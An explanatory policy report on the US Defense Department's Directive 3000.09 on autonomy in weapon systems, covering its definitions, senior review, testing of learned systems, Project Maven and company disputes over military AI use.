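# Testing Military AI Under Competitive Pressure: US Directive 3000.09 on Autonomy in Weapons

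## Which weapons US policy counts as autonomous

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It dates from 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It addresses unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Examples include a missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft, or a strike on a legitimate target causing more collateral damage than the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows.

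Crews with ordinary weapons also make such mistakes, but when a weapon picks its own targets, there may be nobody able to catch the error before the weapon fires. The directive lists many possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, lost communications, confusion between operator and machine, and unforeseen battlefield situations. It aims to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while still letting the weapon do its job. Under the glossary's definition, this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never firing.

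A Defense Department directive is a standing order that sets policy and assigns responsibilities. Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies and the combatant commands, which run military operations. It does not apply to agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. Because the directive is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. However, a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

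The main safeguard is testing. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Engineers carry out developmental testing while they build a weapon, and military users carry out operational testing in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official independent of the programmes that build the weapons, oversees operational testing of major weapons. All of this applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the category affects whether a weapon may also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

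### Who selects the target

Under the directive's 2023 glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

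In a semi-autonomous weapon, only the choice of target has to stay with a person. The weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target in the final approach. The Congressional Research Service points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so a crude weapon can count as autonomous when a very advanced one does not.

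The classification then depends largely on what counts as choosing a target. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than a type of tank. Without that limit, an operator could "select" every tank of one model in a country, leave the weapon to find them, and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

The directive classes a homing missile fired at a tank formation that an operator has picked out as semi-autonomous, even if it locks on only after launch, when nobody can call it back. To qualify, crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification thus depends partly on how people use the missile. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the national security law site Just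 Security, describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to strike. It counts as autonomous if its task is to find any radar of a given type, because the operator chooses only the area and the class of object, and the munition selects the particular radar. Israel's Harpy could do this from the early 1990s, long before modern AI, and Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If an operator instead sends the same drone against one known radar at a known site, the case for calling it semi-autonomous is much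 stronger.

A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode is autonomous as well. It detects incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot and fires on its own, because a crew would not have time to approve each shot. If a sailor can halt it, it counts as operator-supervised. The directive exempts this kind of defensive use from senior review, but not from testing.

Some weapons fit more than one definition because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *meant* to do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator watches. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The directive decides such cases by intended use, and exempts a weapon from senior review as semi-autonomous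 only if it has no mode meant for autonomous use. Commanders may not use such a weapon autonomously, or modify it to work that way, without specific approval, so a rule may be all that separates the two categories for a drone like the Altius.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, and it covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to:

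- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a reconnaissance drone
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Mines are a slightly odd omission, because a mine attacks whatever sets it off with no operator involved, which would seem to fit the definition of autonomy well. The last item has the largest consequences for AI, because software that helps people find targets, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, falls outside the directive if it is not part of a weapon system. A system outside the directive is not subject to its testing rules or its senior review, so in that respect these outer limits matter more than the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

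### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports have often treated it as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the directive is meant to ensure that the department can field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. The spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

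A more persistent misreading, which officials repeat, is that the directive requires a "human in the loop", a person who authorises each engagement. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that Pelini was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase "human in the loop" does not occur in the 2023 text, and requiring a person to authorise each engagement would make little sense alongside a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. The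 official may have been describing current practice, which could change without any change to the directive.

The directive requires designs to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control. On this reading, a captain who switches the ship's gun to automatic, knowing the threat, the surrounding traffic and how the gun behaves, has exercised judgment even though nobody approves the individual shots.

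The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. In an August 2018 white paper, the US government called it "a flexible term" and argued that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This makes practical sense, because a crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to decide, while planners of a strike on a fixed site may have days, and one fixed rule would suit one of them badly. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current version of the directive was drafted to adapt to new technology.

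Critics answer that a standard without a definition is hard to enforce. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Without a minimum, a tester or a member of Congress would struggle to show that a given design falls short. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill the gap in June 2026 with its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft keeps the phrase but would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Engineers can check for features like these, but the features do not settle how much thought a commander must give to a strike. NOTUS found the bill's text inadequate on that point.

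The criticism of the phrase itself is fair, but other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show the weapon's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing can show that a weapon fails either requirement.

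### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 order

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The department made a minor change to the text in May 2017 but left the definitions alone. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

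The Defense Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, expanding it from the original 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added the department's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change".

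President Trump ordered the next revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that to keep up with AI. The memorandum does not specify which definitions or procedures should change. The update must fit the administration's wider AI policy, which calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so a drafter could cite that policy to support a looser or a stricter directive.

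Reactions differed. Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change", Breaking Defense reported, and pointed out that the department had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thought the deadline was tight. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to warn about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

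The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No updated directive had been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest one the public can read. The department may have acted without the public knowing, since the notice required by law goes to congressional committees. Its plans for using autonomous weapons have moved ahead. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memo of 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations.

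### Proposals to change the definitions

The order set off a debate about whether the directive's categories still fit the technology. The most ambitious proposal is CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. They argue that people read the definition with a drone or a missile in mind, but the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands many drones at once. Such software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to hit them. If it does so without an operator, it selects and engages targets in the sense the directive describes. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that directs the force.

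Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a battle management system called Delta connects drones, sensors and commanders. This supports the claim that such software has become central to fighting, but it is weaker evidence that the software already decides whom to attack. They describe fully autonomous decisions at this level as a future development.

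The proposal's intended scope is also somewhat at odds with its definition. Under the proposal, the directive is supposed to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include much software that only recommends targets. But the proposal's definition excludes a program that waits for a person to approve each target, because that program does not engage without further intervention. It is also debatable how much the proposal would change for software wired directly to weapons. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's general dictionary of military terms, and such software is arguably already part of the system.

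The Just Security article proposes a smaller change. It would keep the three categories but have the Pentagon define how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, which would help with the case of the scattered tanks. It would also have the update specify where AI agents fit if they aren't tied to any one weapon but plan and carry out several steps of an operation, or offer commanders courses of action. The update could do this without calling every such agent a weapon.

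The House Armed Services Committee's own draft of the defense bill would instead direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported in June 2026. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called that a "big change". The directive would then cover planning software, which it now leaves out, even when a person makes every decision to fire. That would make it broader than the definition Bondar and Mande propose.

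## Senior review and the testing it requires

Suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition that searches an area and destroys any radar of a given type. Such a munition counts as autonomous, so under the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use).

The Army could do a lot of work before the first review. In a major programme, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. In other programmes it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The Army could therefore fly an early version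 against test radars without senior review. It could not treat operational use of the same prototypes in a war zone as an experiment, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded once it enters operational use.

### What the officials verify

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who is responsible for buying and maintaining weapons, joins them for the review before fielding. At each review, the three officials must verify seven points, which the table groups by subject.

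| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment (one point) | Demonstrations show that the weapon, doctrine and training allow such judgment; crews have and use adequate training and doctrine; trained operators can readily understand the controls (three points) |
| Limits on the attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or breaks off or gets operator input; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets (two points) | No separate point |
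| Failure and interference | The design minimizes failures and includes protection against tampering and cyberattack | Those protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic testing to a sufficient standard | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
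| AI | Plans exist for following the department's AI ethics principles and strategy | The use of AI in the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans. For the radar hunter, the Army might have to explain what the munition does if the radar switches off during the dive, or if fuel runs low before it finds anything. It would also have to show how the design and the rules for use protect other emitters, such as a civilian air traffic radar with a similar signal. At the second review, officials need evidence from the finished weapon and the people trained to use it.

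Oddly, the fielding list has no separate point on time, area or risks to non-targets. The limits on time and area still apply, since the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" in them. Risks to bystanders would come up in the final legal review and probably in testing. But the officials explicitly check all three only while the weapon is still a design.

### Exemptions, modified weapons and waivers

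Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
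- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling an engine with radio waves

Both defensive exemptions are limited to weapons that target equipment. The radar hunter fits none of the four.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and may be the loosest. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them without senior approval. An operator would have to be able to stop the cannon, but it would still be unclear what counts as "defending".

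The 2023 text also extended the exemption for base defense to networked weapons that are not at the base. Breaking Defense interprets this to mean that such a weapon may keep firing after it loses contact with its remote supervisor. This reading seems to conflict with the definition of operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed so that an operator can intervene even when something fails.

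A programme must document its claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. If its managers are unsure, they can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the directive created in 2023. The group's members come from the offices of the reviewing officials, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, the Joint Staff and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The group supports the officials during reviews and helps programmes spot problems beforehand. Horowitz described it to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house" for people who want to know whether their system needs review. The group has no vote on approval. It advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks, so it might never hear of a weapon whose managers are wrongly confident that it is exempt.

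A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Retraining the radar hunter to attack trucks would surely need new approvals, but adding one more model of radar to its targets might not. The directive does not define "substantially". Turning an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review unless an exemption applies. The campaign group Human Rights Watch suggested in its 2023 assessment that these rules could address an old complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

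In cases of "urgent military need", the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define such a need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver can remove both approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the testing rules, which are in a different section. The legal review also still applies, because a separate order, Directive 5000.01, requires it. The department has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*. Even with a waiver, the Army would still have to test the radar hunter, but it would not have to satisfy three officials outside the Army that the testing was good enough.

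### The testing rules

Section 3 of the directive contains the testing rules. They apply however the department buys a weapon and whether or not the Pentagon's central testing offices oversee it, so they also cover weapons exempt from senior review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others designated for the office's oversight, but the services must test the rest as well.

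Testers must use realistic conditions and assume an adversary who adapts. For the radar hunter, a team playing the enemy could switch off its radars, move them between flights and set out decoys. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which can appear when parts interact, even if each works as designed. For instance, several munitions might all dive on the strongest signal and leave the rest of the site untouched. The rules also call for repeated cyber testing. If the weapon uses AI, testers must check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data, which would matter if the enemy changed its radar signals.

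After the first round of operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features, with automated tools and simulation where feasible. Testers also have to identify new operating states, such as "searching", "tracking" or "diving", and changes in how the weapon moves between them. If an update let the munition go straight from losing a signal to attacking the radar's last known position, for example, the Director could require a new operational test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes to a weapon's operating state caused by machine learning would also require retesting.

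None of these rules gives a maximum failure rate. The directive requires "minimizing" failure to bring unintended engagements to an "acceptable" level, but it sets no number for that level. It does make the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Testing must also be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. There is a decent case for leaving out a universal figure, since a failure rate that is tolerable for an interceptor over open sea could be intolerable for a munition circling above a town. But without a figure for the particular weapon, it is hard to tell when testing has gone on long enough.

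### Why learned systems are hard to test

A conventional radar seeker might compare each signal with a list of frequencies and pulse patterns that engineers wrote down. A machine-learning seeker derives its criteria from examples, and engineers often cannot tell in advance how it will treat a new signal. Testers normally try a limited set of conditions and infer what happens between and beyond them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, machine learning undermines this approach because these systems can react chaotically to small changes in input and no underlying theory supports such inferences.

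Testers cannot try every condition. If only ten things affected the seeker, such as terrain, weather and the radar's power, and each had five possible settings, there would be about 9.8 million combinations. At ten trials a day, testing each of them once would take more than 2,600 years.

The training data will also lack some of the conditions that matter, such as a radar that the enemy modified last month. Deliberate deception makes this worse, because an enemy who discovers a signal that fools the seeker can broadcast it every day, even if it would otherwise turn up only once in a million flights.

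Frequent updates also complicate testing. Militaries have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but Wood and Hamilton point out that testing can take longer than developing the next version. Even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development. The directive already requires a first review before formal development, but most of the evidence about how the weapon behaves still arrives late.

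The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because he considers the most advanced general-purpose models "simply not reliable enough". The Pentagon is not publicly known to use such models inside autonomous weapons. A seeker trained only to recognise radars is a far narrower system, so Amodei's judgment does not directly apply to it.

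### What a clean test record can show

An illustrative calculation, which the directive does not prescribe, shows roughly how much testing is needed to establish a low failure rate. A trial counts as a failure if the munition attacks anything other than the right type of radar. If each trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make the run even less likely. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*.

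If a weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 300 such trials, they can claim only that it is below 1 in 100. At ten trials a day, the longer test takes 300 days and the shorter one 30. The shorter test is more likely to pass an unreliable weapon. A munition that fails once in every 200 attacks has about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and almost no chance of completing 3,000. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630.

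These figures are optimistic because real trials are rarely independent. If the Army flies 100 trials in each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario almost entirely decides the outcome, the evidence is worth closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. The bound is then about 1 in 10. Trials on one range, against the same few radar emulators, can all miss the same flaw. The trials must also be representative of real use, and an adaptive enemy will try to create conditions that they did not cover. If the developer changes the software every month, much of the evidence from a 300-day test will come from old versions.

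Simulation can help with some of this. The Army could run millions of simulated attacks, include conditions too rare or dangerous to stage, and repeat them after each update. Testers could then use the failures to choose what to test in real flights. But a million runs without a failure would show only that failures are rare in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out how a signal reflects off wet hillsides, every run will miss failures that depend on it. The Army would still need real flights, partly to check whether the simulator predicts their results correctly.

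### Human Rights Watch's criticisms

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Its most basic objection is that the directive prohibits nothing. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, but the directive allows both if officials approve them or the Deputy Secretary waives the review. The group also shares the complaint that the directive does not define "appropriate", and adds that it does not make clear who decides what level of judgment qualifies.

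Some of its other criticisms concern changes in wording. The 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 text often requires only "sufficient confidence". This objection is weaker than it looks, because Section 3 still uses "ensure" and no number of successful trials can show that the failure rate is zero. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined "sufficient".

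Human Rights Watch also argues that the new definition of unintended engagement is narrower. The old one covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, and the new one covers force "against" them, which might leave out civilians harmed when a weapon hits something else. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The new definition explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage, so it still covers at least some of the harm that worries Human Rights Watch.

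Other experts saw the revision mainly as a clearer path to approval. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one, and that the new version supplied "the mechanics". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give programme managers a "green light", because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy. The clearer process addresses the complaint about vagueness well, but it does not meet the demand for prohibitions. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected because the directive "facilitates" the development of autonomous weapons.

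### The public record of reviews and waivers

Nobody outside the government can say how many weapons have gone through senior review, or how many have received waivers. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received waivers.

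The department has since become less open. In January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. That August, a senior official told DefenseScoop, "we have started that process," but gave no details because they were classified. The remark suggests that at least one review had begun, but not that any weapon had been approved. In July 2026, Just Security reported that there was no public evidence that the US military had authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied it either.

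Congress should know more than the public does about these weapons. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The following year's law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

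Liang reports that the Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the defense bill would put the review process and criteria for testing into law. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

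## Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. Drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) were recording more footage than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a team in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) to supply computer vision software that would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. The team also had to organise the labelling of training data, find computing power and add new algorithms to existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

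Robert Work placed Maven under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. Jack Shanahan, then an Air Force general, directed it, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, was chief of the team. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and soon had its software in use against ISIS. Most defense programmes take years or decades to reach the battlefield. Military intelligence users strongly praised the software, which suggests it was useful but doesn't show how often it mislabelled something.

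The early aims were modest. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor described an initial focus on 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Google was one of Project Maven's contractors. Critical researchers, in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018), described its contribution as open-source deep learning technology and engineering expertise. Anyone could download the open-source software, so the engineers were probably scarcer.

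### Software that proposes targets

Suppose an algorithm marks a truck in drone video as a probable rocket launcher. An analyst checks the image, a commander orders a strike, and a crew fires a guided missile at the truck. Because a person selected the truck, the missile is at most semi-autonomous, and the program that found the truck falls outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon system. The program's developers may still face other oversight. Work's memo gave Maven a steering group from the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the services and the Pentagon's lawyers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation received a copy, but Work did not name that office to the group.

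If the operator approves each proposal in five seconds, the weapon's classification stays the same, because the directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target. But the operator relies more on the software to tell a launcher from an ordinary truck. If a share *e* of the software's proposals are wrong, and the operator catches a share *c* of those errors, then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all proposals become mistaken strikes. For example, if 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, an operator who catches 90% of the errors lets 5 through, and one who catches 10% lets 45 through. An operator who catches none adds no protection, so the results are as bad as if the software had fired by itself, although a weapon that did fire by itself would normally need senior review.

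The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" helps somewhat here because it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. An official could object that five seconds is too short for any judgment. But the missile's designers may have met all the directive's requirements, and the haste comes from software and working practices outside the weapon.

How the operator's approval is obtained can matter more than speed. If the software were connected to the missile and fired it unless the operator objected within ten seconds, the operator would no longer be selecting the target. The software and missile together would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless an exemption applied. An operator who never objects could produce the same strikes as one who approves everything without looking, but only the system that fires without approval counts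 as autonomous.

### The protest of 2018

In March 2018, news reports revealed Google's role in Project Maven. By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They asked Google to cancel its work on the project and adopt a public, enforceable policy against ever building technology for war. Google did not immediately change course. By mid-May, about 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen had resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). One who resigned said they could no longer recommend in good faith that anyone join the company.

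The letter's main argument was that "Google should not be in the business of war". Its signatories objected to helping with military surveillance that could have lethal results. In passages quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the work no less risky for Google, whose products reach directly into the lives of billions of people. This is a good reason for Google to stay out, but it does not show that Maven would be safer without Google.

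Outside researchers worried more broadly that companies holding personal data from people all over the world were allying themselves with one country's military. Peter Asaro, a scholar who supported the employees, questioned whether Google should contribute to programmes that advance the development of autonomous weapons. Maven's tool alerted analysts to 38 kinds of object. A weapon that picks its own targets also has to recognise them, so progress on the tool could help in developing such weapons.

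Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a staff meeting, and the company called its work "non-offensive", according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. A spokesman added that most people had signed the employees' protest letter before the company had a chance to explain. "Non-offensive" is fair in that the software did not fire weapons, but better analysis of drone video can also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

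Work's memo argued that the Pentagon had to adopt AI faster to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Cukor said "We are in an AI arms race", although his example was competition among internet companies. There is little evidence that Google's withdrawal helped America's rivals, although the arms-race argument could easily be extended to claim that a refusal by a leading American company does so. Rivals could already download the open-source software, and other contractors were available to continue the work. Losing Google's engineers may still have delayed Maven or reduced its quality, but there is no public measure of how much.

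At the start of June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Digital Trends covered the decision in *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*. On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who had signed an academic letter supporting the employees, noted that Google pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. The pledge covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It is debatable whether that wording covers software that sorts drone video for analysts, the kind of work that had caused the protest.

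Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives explained the new principles partly by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead it. Google is now a military supplier again. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

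### Maven after Google

Other contractors continued the work, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir. Besides labeling video, its Maven Smart System combines data and intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon's AI chief said the system has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

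The war with Iran sped up Maven's growth. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's conference remarks that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Not all of them choose targets, since the Pentagon is extending the system to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. In March, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. The department had already raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion.

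At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. People could still have checked every target at that pace, because many can work at once. Ten minutes of scrutiny for each would take about 57 hours of work a day, which eight people could do in eight-hour shifts. It would be more useful to know how long operators spent on each proposal, how many they rejected and how many strikes hit the wrong thing. It is also unclear from Stanley's total how many of the targets Maven proposed.

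### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Eight years after the Google protest, another company tried to limit what the military could do with its AI. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A program that helped people find targets would probably not have broken the ban on autonomous warfare, as long as people still chose what to attack.

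In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected to any company holding a veto over the military. He said he had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns.

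The Pentagon's demand offered limited reassurance because "lawful" is a lower bar than the directive. A contract that allowed every lawful use would still allow autonomous weapons even if a later version of the directive dropped senior review. Anthropic's ban was also weak because it was purely contractual, and the company could not see the military's prompts or enforce the ban technically.

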